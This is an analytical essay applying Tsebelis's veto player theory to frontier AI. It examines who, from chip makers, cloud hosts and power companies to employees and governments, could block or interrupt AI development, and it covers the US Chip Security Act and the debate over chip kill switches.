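# Veto players and frontier AI: who can block it, and who gains from deadlock

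## What is a veto player, and who around a frontier AI system could be one?

A veto player is an individual or collective actor that must agree before a policy can change. The term comes from comparative politics. George Tsebelis introduced it in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) to compare the capacity of presidencies, parliaments and coalitions to change policy. Other writers have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence, where chip makers, cloud companies, developers, employees and governments all have some power to refuse.

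### Veto players, the status quo and policy stability

The United States is the usual example. An ordinary federal law needs the agreement of three veto players: the House of Representatives and the Senate, which are collective and decide by vote, and the President, who is an individual. Two-thirds majorities in both chambers can override the President's veto (Tsebelis 2000, *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*). In Greece, an ordinary law needs only a vote of the single-chamber Parliament.

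A chamber that can only delay a bill is not a veto player. Tsebelis therefore classes Britain with the one-chamber systems, because the House of Commons can overrule the House of Lords. He does count some players who have no formal place in lawmaking, such as a powerful interest group in its own policy area, the army in some countries, unions and employers where they settle wages jointly with the government, or the chair of a Senate committee who can block a nomination. He leaves these out when he compares many countries, on the assumption that they cancel out over time, but for single cases he writes that "one must identify all the relevant veto players". Frontier AI is a single case, and most of those who might block it are informal players of this kind.

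The status quo is the rule or practice that continues if the actors agree on nothing. Often it is the existing law. In a country where last year's budget applies until parliament passes a new one, last year's budget is the status quo. Tsebelis remarks that "default solution" would be more exact, because a failure to agree sometimes leads to an outcome very different from what came before.

Policy stability is the difficulty of making a significant change to the status quo. In the 1995 article, it increases with the number of veto players, the distance between their positions (their lack of congruence) and the cohesion of each collective player, meaning how much its members agree.

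In *Veto Players*, the book that sets out his full theory, Tsebelis (2002) warns against hearing "stability" as praise and describes his own position as agnostic. People who like the status quo will prefer institutions that make change hard, and people who dislike it will prefer institutions that can move quickly. Quick change is welcome when a small minority controls the government, as in France before the Revolution or in South Africa under apartheid, and unwelcome when the status quo consists of established civil rights. He also gives the example of budget deficits, where many veto players tend to preserve whatever level a country already has, so Italy keeps its large deficits and Switzerland its small ones. Tsebelis calls the underlying point a tautology and says he is surprised how often people ignore it.

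### The stages of a frontier AI system

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes such a system as a chain that runs through the model, the computing power, the application and the deployment, crosses borders, and has no single organisation in charge of the whole. Dividing this chain more finely, into six stages, makes veto players easier to find.

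The first possible veto players are those who control the supply of chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of accelerators, which are processors specialised for neural network arithmetic. A few companies design them, and fewer still can manufacture the most advanced ones. The designer could refuse to sell them, the manufacturer could refuse to make them, and a government could withhold an export licence. All three have much less control after delivery. Engineers have discussed building chips that limit how fast they exchange data, so that buyers couldn't join them into clusters large enough for frontier training. No such chips exist today, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

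The accelerators then go into a data centre, a building with ample electricity, cooling and fast connections between the machines. Some developers own their data centres and others rent capacity from a cloud provider. The provider could turn a developer away, ration its access to accelerators or suspend its account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this control as deployable now because cloud companies already use it routinely. A planning authority or a power company could also delay the data centre.

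The developer carries out a training run in a data centre. This computation lasts weeks or months and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the training data. The company's management decides whether to start. The engineers or the cloud provider could refuse, and so could a government where the law requires its approval.

Training produces a set of files with the final values of those numbers, called the weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. The developer's leaders can refuse to publish the weights or share them with a partner, and this is the last point at which a refusal can do much to control the files. Once the weights are public, *Who Can Say No?* observes, there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

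Deployment is when the developer, or a cloud provider under contract, makes the model available through a website or programming interface and answers requests on its own machines. The developer's management can withhold or delay a model, and a cloud provider can decline to host it. Governments have also intervened at this stage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on frontier models, reports that a US executive order of June 2026 created a standing process for government review of frontier models before release. A directive that same month applied export controls to a model that was already running.

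The last stage is use by a particular customer, such as a bank assessing loans or an army choosing targets. The developer can refuse the customer through its terms of service. The customer's managers or staff can decline to use the model for a given task, or stop one of the model's decisions before it takes effect. Governments may also be able to block customers, since *Sovereign by necessity?* cites reports that leading developers have accepted government approval rights over the customers for their most advanced systems.

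Under Tsebelis's definition, an actor who can refuse at one of these stages is a veto player only if the change requires that actor's agreement. A cloud provider that turns a developer away is not a veto player if the developer can do the training run with a rival instead.

### Consent beforehand, interruption, and running the system

Being "able to stop it" can mean two different powers. Prior consent is a veto over an act that cannot begin without approval. The power to interrupt is the ability to stop something already running, without anyone else's agreement. The US measures of June 2026 come close to an example of each. A review before release is a form of prior consent if the reviewer can refuse, but not if the reviewer can only give advice, since the developer is then free to go ahead. The directive showed a power to interrupt. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, an administrative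 order can withdraw a commercially served model "at any time, without notice", and the customer usually has no remedy under the contract.

Being able to block a frontier AI system is different from operating it. The operator is whoever runs the training cluster or serves the model day to day and can act without asking first. The operator may not be the owner, since a cloud provider may own every chip in a cluster whose daily work a tenant directs. *Who Can Say No?* lists asset managers and pension funds among the actors with a lever of their own. They hold trillions in exposure to frontier AI, but none of them serves a model. The distinction matters because a blocker can at most prevent things, while the operator can keep acting as others deliberate.

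Tsebelis built his theory for legislation, and prior consent has the same form. The old law stays in force until every veto player accepts the bill, so a player can block it simply by refusing. A developer that must obtain a licence before a training run is in the same position as the bill's sponsor, because the run does not happen if the licensing body refuses. The theory's questions therefore apply with little adjustment: how many bodies must approve, how far apart their positions are, and whether each body is united.

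The power to shut down a running model doesn't fit the idea of a veto player well. Once a model is serving customers, its continued operation is the status quo and needs nobody's agreement. An official who shuts it down changes the status quo alone, which in Tsebelis's scheme makes the official look more like a sole decision-maker than a veto player. Political scientists call some presidents strong because they have similar powers, such as dismissing a government or declaring a state of emergency, but Tsebelis treats these powers as "irrelevant to my analysis" because he is counting who must agree to a law.

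Tsebelis does not count the power to delay a bill as a veto, though he concedes that delay can kill one. In his work with Jeannette Money, he found cases in which the House of Lords held up a bill until an election and the matter lapsed. His model cannot represent this because it ignores how impatient the players are. Interrupting a training run is also a delay. How much a three-week pause harms a developer depends on what its competitors do in the meantime, and the basic model has no variable for that.

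### An early application: Belfield on military AI

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) surveys campaigns by AI researchers and technology workers between 2013 and 2019. The main text explains their successes using theories about expert communities and workers' bargaining power, and a short appendix applies veto player theory to the same actors.

The appendix concerns military AI in the United States, especially lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and kill targets on their own. Belfield describes a status quo in which few American AI organisations, and hardly any of the prominent ones, did research on such weapons for the government. The government and the management of several organisations wanted widespread collaboration instead. He argues that three players (employees, management and the US government) had to agree to this change, but a significant group of employees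 did not.

The best-known case is Google's work on Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that became public in March 2018. In April about 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and in October it also withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract.

Belfield then goes through the three factors from Tsebelis's 1995 article. The *number* of veto players was not high, though it was higher than expected. Management and government seem to have believed that they were in a two-player game and were unprepared for a third player. *Congruence* was low, because many governments and managers wanted military collaboration to be both widespread and uncontroversial, while many employees, perhaps most, did not. (If the employees' position had fallen between those of management and government, their veto would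 have changed nothing.) On *cohesion*, he judges the AI community fairly united, though its members were still debating how far to work with the military at all. He concludes that low congruence and fair cohesion had helped the community achieve some successes as a veto player, and that this was broadly likely to continue. He left open whether the community would stay cohesive.

Belfield's count of three holds up better for one company than for a whole country. Google's employees had no formal right to approve contracts; their influence came from being hard to replace. Their refusal also binds only Google. If the Pentagon can place the same work with another firm, the project can go ahead without their agreement, even if Google's participation depended on it. Belfield is suitably modest in his own summary, writing that the activism had "temporarily paused" the relationship between the US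 military and technology firms, and perhaps complicated it for good. His evidence ends in 2019, so it cannot settle who holds a veto over military AI in 2026. The appendix is best read as a demonstration that the theory can handle actors outside government.

### Restraint or deadlock

Belfield asks when a veto holds. An older dispute is whether more vetoes are desirable, and the introduction to Tsebelis's book quotes both sides. Montesquieu thought that two halves of a legislature protect liberty when each can block the other. Madison added that sinister combinations become less likely the more the two chambers differ. The Roman historian Livy, by contrast, wrote of the tribunes who represented the common people that "their power was shattering itself by their own veto". They could obstruct, but the other party held the executive offices and went on governing.

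*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that universities, funders and affected communities should have a formal power to halt the transfer or deployment of AI research when a credible risk of military misuse appears. It argues that responsibility is now spread so thinly along the chain of actors involved that everyone can disclaim it. In the paper's toy model, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is α^(n−1)/n, where n is the number of actors in the chain and α is the probability that each coordinates with the rest. With the default values of six actors and α = 0.95, the share is about 13 per cent. A binding veto raises it to 100 per cent, but only because the paper assigns it that value, so the model illustrates the claim without supporting it. The paper's argument is also for one binding veto rather than many vetoes.

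*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) comes closer to defending a system with many veto players. It discusses chips that would run only under rules accepted by a group of approvers, so any one approver could in effect block the entire industry. The paper suggests this could be seen as a merit, since frontier development would then need the consent of all major stakeholders. It also says major states would probably find an indefinite ban on their own frontier research unacceptable.

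Livy had the opposite worry, that blockers may restrain only each other. Suppose one chamber of a legislature wants to keep a powerful new model off the market, the other does not, and neither will give way. If the law already forbids release without a licence, and both chambers must agree to repeal it, their disagreement keeps the requirement in force and restrains the developer. If there is no such law, both must agree to pass one, and the same disagreement leaves the developer free to release the model, improve it and release the next.

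## How does the theory predict whether anything can change?

In the two-chamber example, the disagreement was the same both times and only the existing law differed. Tsebelis models such cases spatially. Policies are points on a line or a map, each veto player has a favourite point, and the distances between these points determine which changes all the players would accept.

### Ideal points, the winset and the core

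Tsebelis starts with a legislature that must set budgets for defence and social security. Every pair of budgets is a point on a map, with defence on one axis and social security on the other. Each legislator has an *ideal point*, the pair he would choose if he decided alone. He prefers pairs nearer to that point and is indifferent between pairs at the same distance from it, which form an *indifference circle*. Real legislators may mind an overspend more than an underspend, but Tsebelis argues that allowing for this would complicate the drawing without affecting the logic.

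The status quo is a point on the same map. If a circle around a legislator's ideal point passes through the status quo, he prefers everything inside the circle to the status quo. When one person decides, policy moves to his ideal point, and it moves again if he changes his mind or someone replaces him. When two people must agree, they can move policy only to points inside both circles. This overlap is the *winset*, the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo, and policy cannot change if it is empty.

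Majority voting allows change much more easily than vetoes do. With three legislators, any two can outvote the third, and unless the three ideal points lie on one straight line, some pair can always find a point they both prefer to the status quo. If each of the three has a veto, change is possible only within the area common to all three circles, and there may be no such area. In the European Community, every government could by convention block a decision in the Council of Ministers until the Single European Act of 1987 brought in qualified majority voting. According to Tsebelis, hundreds of laws followed and the single market was complete within five years.

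Tsebelis measures policy stability by the size of the winset, the set of proposals that could defeat the status quo. A larger winset is more likely to contain a proposal that also satisfies some outside constraint. A small winset allows only small changes, and the players may not bother with them if negotiating takes time or effort. The measure covers only the potential for change, since players who could agree on something may still fail to do so.

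The *core* is the set of outcomes that the veto players cannot unanimously agree to replace. On a line, it is the stretch between the two outermost ideal points. With three players in two dimensions, it is the triangle formed by their ideal points. Any move from a point inside the triangle takes at least one player further from his ideal, so that player refuses, whereas some move from any point outside it brings all three closer. Tsebelis credits Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller's *The Core of the Constitution* (1987) with the first coherent analysis of this kind. He prefers the winset because a core rarely exists when bodies decide several issues by majority vote.

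### Number, distance and cohesion

Three propositions in the 1995 article connect the winset to the factors Belfield later borrowed. Adding a veto player never enlarges the winset, because any change that four players all accept, any three of them accept too. Moving one player further from another along the line through both doesn't enlarge it either.

The proposition on cohesion concerns collective players, such as a chamber that votes by majority. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the members' ideal points into two halves, and it lies near the centre of those points. If the yolk's centre is at distance *d* from the status quo and its radius is *r*, every outcome that a majority would accept lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. A chamber whose yolk has a radius of 0.5 and is centred 5 units from the status quo may accept outcomes up to 6 units from that centre,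 while an individual in the same place would accept none more than 5 units away. The more the members disagree, the larger the yolk usually is and the more room there is for a deal. Tsebelis uses this to explain why President Clinton's large health-care plan failed in Congress although smaller changes later passed. If the House, the Senate and the President had been three individuals with the status quo between them, even the small changes would have been impossible.

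The effect reverses when a body needs more than a simple majority. If a proposal must win two-thirds of the votes, a united body can act more easily than a divided one, whose decisive voter may be far from the centre.

Many veto players with positions far apart will produce policy stability, but policy can also be stable without these conditions. Tsebelis says only that few veto players "may or may not" produce instability.

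### Absorption

A new veto player makes no difference if its ideal point lies between those of the existing players. It accepts every change they can all agree on, so the winset stays the same. Tsebelis calls this absorption. On a map of policy positions, "between" means inside the shape formed by joining the outermost ideal points.

His proof by contradiction assumes that player A lies inside the shape formed by a group of players but still makes a difference. Then there is some outcome X that everyone in the group prefers to the status quo and A does not. A straight line crossing the midpoint between the status quo and X at right angles separates the players nearer to X from the rest. Everyone who prefers X is nearer to X, so the whole group is on X's side of the line and A is on the other side. But if the whole group is on one side of a straight line, the shape between them is on that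 side too, so A cannot be inside it.

For example, when French President François Mitterrand faced a right-wing parliamentary majority, he refused to sign the government's ordinances, which are decrees with the force of law. The majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. A president from the majority's side would have had the same power to refuse but no reason to use it.

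### The agenda setter

The winset shows which outcomes are possible, but not which one will happen. To predict that, Tsebelis looks at who makes the proposal. This *agenda setter* makes an offer that the others can only accept or refuse, so he picks the acceptable outcome closest to his own ideal point. In the United States, Congress drafts the bill and the President signs or vetoes it, so Tsebelis concludes that Congress has more power over legislation, despite the label "presidential system". In parliamentary systems, the government usually has the advantage.

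The agenda setter's advantage shrinks as the winset does. If only a few outcomes can replace the status quo, it matters little who chooses among them, and if none can, the right to propose gives no advantage.

### An example on a line

A line from 0 (no deployment of a new AI model) to 10 (unrestricted deployment) can illustrate the theory with numbers. All positions in this example are invented for illustration. The status quo is 2, perhaps a small trial with a few customers. The developer's ideal point is 9, the cloud host's is 7 and the regulator's is 4, and all three must agree to any change.

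A player whose ideal point *x* is above 2 accepts anything between 2 and 2*x* − 2, because 2*x* − 2 is as far above the ideal point as the status quo is below it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, a research review by the political scientist Steffen Ganghof (2003), gives the same formula. The regulator accepts anything between 2 and 6. The host's limit would be 12 and the developer's 16, so both accept everything from 2 to the end of the scale. The winset is therefore 2 to 6.

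If the developer makes the offer, it proposes almost 6, which leaves the regulator barely better off than before. If the regulator makes the offer, it proposes 4 and the others accept. Who drafts the proposal therefore changes the outcome by nearly two points on the scale, even though both versions need the same three signatures.

The core runs from 4 to 9. The status quo of 2 is outside it, so the three can agree to move. Once they have moved to almost 6, the policy is inside the core and they cannot agree on another change. If the regulator accepts the developer's offer and later wants to move back to 4, the host and the developer will both refuse.

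Adding a chip vendor at 8 makes no difference. The vendor has a veto but would never use it against anything the regulator accepts, so the other veto players absorb it.

An employee veto can shrink the winset or empty it. If the employees' ideal point is 3, they accept only what lies between 2 and 4, so the winset shrinks to that range and the developer's best offer falls from almost 6 to almost 4. If their ideal point is 1, they want less deployment than there is now while everyone else wants more, so the winset is empty and the trial stays as it is.

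| Player | Ideal point | Accepts if the status quo is 2 | Accepts if the status quo is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 9 | 2 to 10 | only 9 |
| Chip vendor | 8 | 2 to 10 | 7 to 9 |
| Cloud host | 7 | 2 to 10 | 5 to 9 |
| Regulator | 4 | 2 to 6 | 0 to 9 |
| Employees (cautious) | 3 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 9 |
| Employees (opposed) | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 9 |

Now suppose the model is already in general use and the status quo is 9. Nobody's opinion or veto has changed, but the developer is at its ideal point and refuses every alternative. The winset is empty again, and this time the deadlock keeps the model in use. The employees at 1 could stop everything when the status quo was 2, but their veto no longer helps them because the change they want needs the developer's consent.

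Without the developer's veto, the regulator and the host could settle anywhere between 5 and 9, and a regulator making the offer would get almost 5. The chip vendor, at 8, would no longer be between the other players, so it would not be absorbed, and its veto would cut the range to between 7 and 9. Whether a player is redundant depends on who else has a veto, so removing one veto can make another matter.

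A legislature can normally restrict a company without its consent. In that case the veto players are the chambers and the president, and the developer's position is safe only as long as one of them shares it.

### Tests on legislation

The best-known test is on labour law. Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, used a database of the International Labour Organization and an international encyclopedia of labour law to collect laws and government decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. He expected governments to produce fewer significant laws when they contained more parties with positions further apart, and more when they lasted longer or differed more from their predecessors. The data supported these expectations. In his book, Tsebelis adds that countries with many veto players pass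 more laws in total, but few are significant and many are minor.

The labour-law study found a modest effect. According to Ganghof, the most ideologically diverse government produced on average about one fewer labour law than a single-party government. The relationship is not statistically significant without four exceptional governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of them stayed in office for a very long time, which gave them more time to pass laws.

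Daniel Treisman studied inflation in 87 countries during the 1970s and 1980s and found that rich federal countries tended to keep low inflation, while developing federal countries tended to keep high inflation. Federal countries have more veto players, so Tsebelis takes this as evidence that veto players preserve the status quo, good or bad. The finding fits less well with some economists' argument that more players make policy worse because each demands a share of public money, which would imply higher inflation in federal countries generally.

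The American evidence at first seemed to fit the theory less well. David Mayhew counted significant federal laws and found no real difference between periods when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency and periods when control was split. Tsebelis replies that the Senate's rules let a minority block a vote unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. After 1979 the minority party always held enough seats to do this, so important bills needed support from both parties even when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. The reply is convincing about the Senate in those years, but it also means that counting veto players only by which party controlled each institution gave the wrong prediction.

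### Ganghof's criticisms

Ganghof thinks researchers can nearly always find an explanation that works if they are free enough in deciding who counts as a veto player. One of his examples is British pension reform. Britain's government was a single powerful player, yet it seemed to make significant concessions. Giuliano Bonoli explained these by dividing the executive into several separate players. Ganghof suggests ministers may instead have revised their beliefs about how much the reform would hurt them.

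Courts raise a similar problem. Tsebelis expects the other players to absorb most constitutional courts, because parties choose judges whose views they know. Ganghof's counterexample is German tax policy, where parties and judges both accept that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. But the parties have to weigh that principle against budgets, elections and efficiency, while the Constitutional Court has to consider what is legally defensible. The court could therefore become a crucial veto player on taxation even though it shares the parties' principle. For the same reason, a regulator and a government that share an aim for AI could disagree about a particular release.

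Ganghof's other main criticism is that researchers can't observe what players want, so they infer it from behaviour, often the same behaviour they are trying to explain. For the labour-law study, Tsebelis relied mainly on experts' placements of parties on a general left–right scale, which did not change over time. Ganghof suspects that if the test had failed, most people would have blamed the scale and kept the theory. He concludes that it may be better to treat the theory as a coherent framework than as something statistics can test. That seems the safer way to use it for frontier AI, where nobody has even a crude scale for the positions of cloud hosts and employees.

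Ganghof also doubts that players accept every improvement, however small. An opposition party may refuse a slightly better policy because the government would take the credit. He measures this reluctance with a *sacrifice ratio*, the greatest distance from its ideal point that a player will accept, divided by the distance between its ideal point and the status quo. In Tsebelis's model the ratio is 1. In the example above, the status quo is 2 and the regulator's ideal point is 4, a distance of 2. With a ratio of 0.6, the regulator would accept a distance of only 1.2, so the developer could get at most 5.2 instead of almost 6. A regulator that expects the public to blame it for any accident might well have a ratio below 1.

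### Where frontier AI fits the model badly

**Positions are hidden.** In the model, the developer knows exactly how far it can push the regulator. But if the regulator's ideal point is 4 and it persuades the developer that the point is 3, the developer offers almost 4, which is nearly perfect for the regulator. Players therefore have a reason to misstate what they want. Tsebelis recognises that an agenda setter can misjudge the other players, and mentions de Gaulle, who called a referendum in 1969 and lost it. Google's management made a comparable mistake over Project Maven, if Belfield is right that it did not expect employees to be a player.

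Still, the model does not require every player's exact position. With a status quo of 2, the developer's ideal point could be anywhere from 4 to 10 without affecting the winset. Only the position of the player closest to the status quo matters, but an error in it shifts the winset's upper limit by twice as much. If the regulator is at 3.5 rather than 4, the upper limit falls from 6 to 5.

**Positions change quickly.** Tsebelis assumes that preferences stay fixed while the players decide. Ganghof's counterexample is the American tax reform of 1986, after which many countries cut their tax rates. Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand, which did not generally favour tax cuts for the rich, cut rates about as much as Margaret Thatcher did. Ganghof argues that finance ministers had changed their minds about what high rates would achieve. When beliefs converge like this, the number of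 veto players may stop mattering.

A serious accident could do the same for AI. If the status quo is 9 and the accident moves the ideal points of both the developer and the host to 6, each accepts any policy between 3 and 9. A regulator could then obtain its ideal of 4, even with every veto still in place. Tsebelis's theory can describe the situation before and after such a shift but cannot predict the shift.

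**Money can buy consent.** The model rules out side payments and gives every issue equal weight. Ganghof argues that without such assumptions even many veto players could easily agree, because each could give way on what mattered less to it. If one point of distance is worth one million dollars to each player and the employees' ideal point is 1, moving from 2 to 5 costs the employees three million and is worth three million each to the developer and the host. The developer and the host could together pay the employees between three and six million, and all three would be better off. The regulator gains from the move anyway, so the winset, which was empty without payments, now contains a deal.

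Tsebelis accepts in a footnote that players sometimes receive payoffs for agreeing, such as a promise that they will get their way on another issue. He leaves such cases out because including them would "make almost all possible outcomes acceptable" and put an end to systematic analysis. That is a good reason to exclude them from a theory of legislation, but they are common among companies, which ordinarily reach agreement by paying each other.

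A cloud host can change the status quo alone by no longer hosting a running AI model, just as an official can by shutting one down. Tsebelis's scheme doesn't account for either case.

Tsebelis's phrase "default solution" helps with part of this. If the hosting contract is about to expire, there will be no deployment without a new agreement, so the starting point is 0, not 9. The host can then offer to continue at 7, its ideal point, and a developer with no other supplier will accept because 7 is much closer to 9 than 0 is. The host could not impose 7 while the contract was running. Its bargaining power comes from the expiry date and lasts only until the developer finds another supplier.

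## Can chip makers and cloud hosts stop a frontier AI system?

According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the frontier AI supply chain have between one and three. If a supplier at one of those steps refused to serve a developer, the developer would find it hard to get around the refusal. But the refusal would mostly block future chips, and a model already in service can run without them.

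### New chips and installed chips

A chip vendor controls the supply of new chips, but it normally has no control over chips already installed, because they work without the vendor's permission.

Suppose a developer has 400,000 accelerators and receives 50,000 more each month (the numbers are invented). If its vendor stops deliveries, the developer will have 400,000 after six months instead of 700,000. It can still serve its current models and carry out any training run that fits on 400,000 chips, but its computing capacity stops growing, which hurts if its competitors keep buying. The vendor therefore has something like a veto over expansion, but it can't stop the developer from using the chips it already has.

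### From lithography to electricity

The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. If ASML stopped selling them, factories would keep making chips on the machines they already have, so AI developers would be affected only after some years, when planned factories failed to open. No other company could replace ASML in that time.

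ASML also has some power over machines it has already sold, because they need its maintenance. The Match Act, a US bill on chipmaking equipment for China, would originally have barred companies like ASML from servicing some existing machines. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators softened this, so the companies would need US permission instead. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Even that would stop only chip production, not existing data centres.

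TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the most advanced accelerators for Nvidia, AMD and Google. The research firm TrendForce estimated TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue at about 70 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. If TSMC stopped work, new accelerators would run short within months, and switching from Nvidia to AMD wouldn't help because both depend on the same factories. Samsung and Intel are the nearest substitutes, but moving a chip design to either would mean redesigning and retesting it, which would probably take more than a year. TSMC would also struggle to block one particular AI system, because its customers are chip designers and the same design goes to many developers.

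Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research estimated that SK Hynix had 62 per cent of shipments in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21 per cent and Samsung 17 per cent. If SK Hynix stopped supplying it, the other two could not quickly replace the lost output, because new memory factories take years to build. If Samsung stopped, the shortage would be smaller. Like TSMC, the memory makers sell to chip designers, so they cannot easily cut off a single developer.

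Nvidia can choose its customers more precisely because it deals with cloud companies and large developers directly, but it is also easier to replace. A developer that Nvidia turned away could rent Nvidia chips from a cloud host, or adapt its software to AMD's accelerators or to the tensor processing units that Google designs and rents out. That would take months of engineering and leave the developer competing for scarce capacity. Anthropic already uses chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so it could lose one supplier and continue on the others.

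A power company can delay a new data centre for years by refusing a connection, and can stop an existing one at once by cutting the supply. Belfield estimates that, if trends continue, the largest training run of 2030 would need 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Few places have that much to spare. However, utilities generally have legal and contractual duties to supply their customers, so a power company could not lawfully disconnect a data centre just because it objected to the model running there. A 2025 Texas law does provide for disconnecting large new users in a grid emergency. Developers can also generate their own electricity, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it brought gas turbines to its Memphis data centre while waiting for a full grid connection.

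### How a vendor could gain the power to interrupt

A chip vendor could interrupt a frontier AI system if it could order its chips to shut down, or if they needed its permission to keep running. Proposed chip controls range from locating a chip to disabling it.

Location verification shows a chip's vendor roughly where the chip is, but does not stop it from running. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes it as a remedy for smuggling, which the small US export-control agency struggles to police. In the main version, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply, which the chip signs with its own secret key. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem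 further away than it is, but never nearer.

Remote licensing would go further. One design in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts up to 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each with an allowance of computation that runs down with use. When the allowance runs out, the block stops the logic it guards from working until a newly signed licence arrives. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100 accelerator.

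A smuggler could defeat a kill switch that waits for a command by keeping the chip off the internet. A licensed chip stops when its allowance runs out, even if it is disconnected. Like an expiring hosting contract, the licence lapses unless the parties agree to renew it, so continued use of the chip would require the issuer's consent at every renewal.

No vendor can do this today with the chips in frontier data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Existing H100s contain counters that track the amount of computation, but these are meant for debugging, and a determined owner could tamper with them through the chip's firmware. In *'Kill switch'* (2026), the columnist Pranjal Sharma found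 no widely documented case of a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it had remotely disabled commercial chips over an export violation.

### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers moved away from remote disabling as they developed the US Chip Security Act, which would require tracking of exported AI chips. In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters he wanted regulators to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill he and others introduced that May focused on tracking, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected that it also told the Commerce Department to assess additional mechanisms, including ones that could degrade a chip's performance or shut it off.

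A House committee approved a revised text of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In June, Republican Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips carry some means of checking whether anyone has illegally diverted them. Audits at the customer's site would count, as would sworn statements from a trusted American company. The text covers only chips designed or marketed for AI data centres and excludes chips inside the United States, so it would not restrict developers training models there.

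The text also states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to the hardware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The June wording is weaker, because it doesn't clearly prohibit the department from requiring one under other powers.

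By early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. The Senate's version of the defence bill included it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Eastland reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed then agreed to put it in the final package, along with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which concerns congressional control over chip exports. Congress still had to pass the package, though it has passed every annual defence bill for half a century.

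The Act would give Nvidia more information but not the power to interrupt a system. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans to go further with a bill for 2027. Anyone operating advanced processors would need a licence, and each processor would have to verify that licence before connecting.

### The security arguments

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published the company's objection to kill switches in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He points out that Nvidia's processors run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as AI data centres, and argues that they should contain no hidden means of disabling them. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), Nvidia reasons that a kill switch would give hackers a way into the chip and introduce other vulnerabilities.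 Nvidia says "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Anyone who stole the means of triggering the switch could use it against every chip that had one.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund agrees with Nvidia about kill switches but argues that location checks are different. A software update could add the checks, and the chip's owner would control the software. They would locate a chip to within about 50 miles but could not read its data or slow it down. This fits Nvidia's stated position that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors, so the two sides disagree about location checks mainly over cost and practicality.

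Nvidia seems to have taken different positions in public and in private on whether the tracking requirements are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays an interview in which Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

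The case for remote disabling is stronger than the campaigners' agreement with Nvidia suggests. With tracking alone, Commerce could learn that chips had reached a forbidden data centre but could not turn them off. Reber's examples are weaker objections to a narrow rule, because a law limited to AI data-centre chips would not cover CT scanners. A disclosed licence requirement also wouldn't be a secret backdoor.

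The danger of a single point of failure remains, in a different form. Someone who stole the licensing key could authorise chips that the issuer had refused, and an attacker who blocked the issuer's servers could cause every licence to expire. Even without an attack, the government with authority over the issuer could shut down foreign customers' data centres by telling it to stop renewing their licences.

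On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips a data centre has and where they are. The software already covered more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024 alone, which is more than the software covered.

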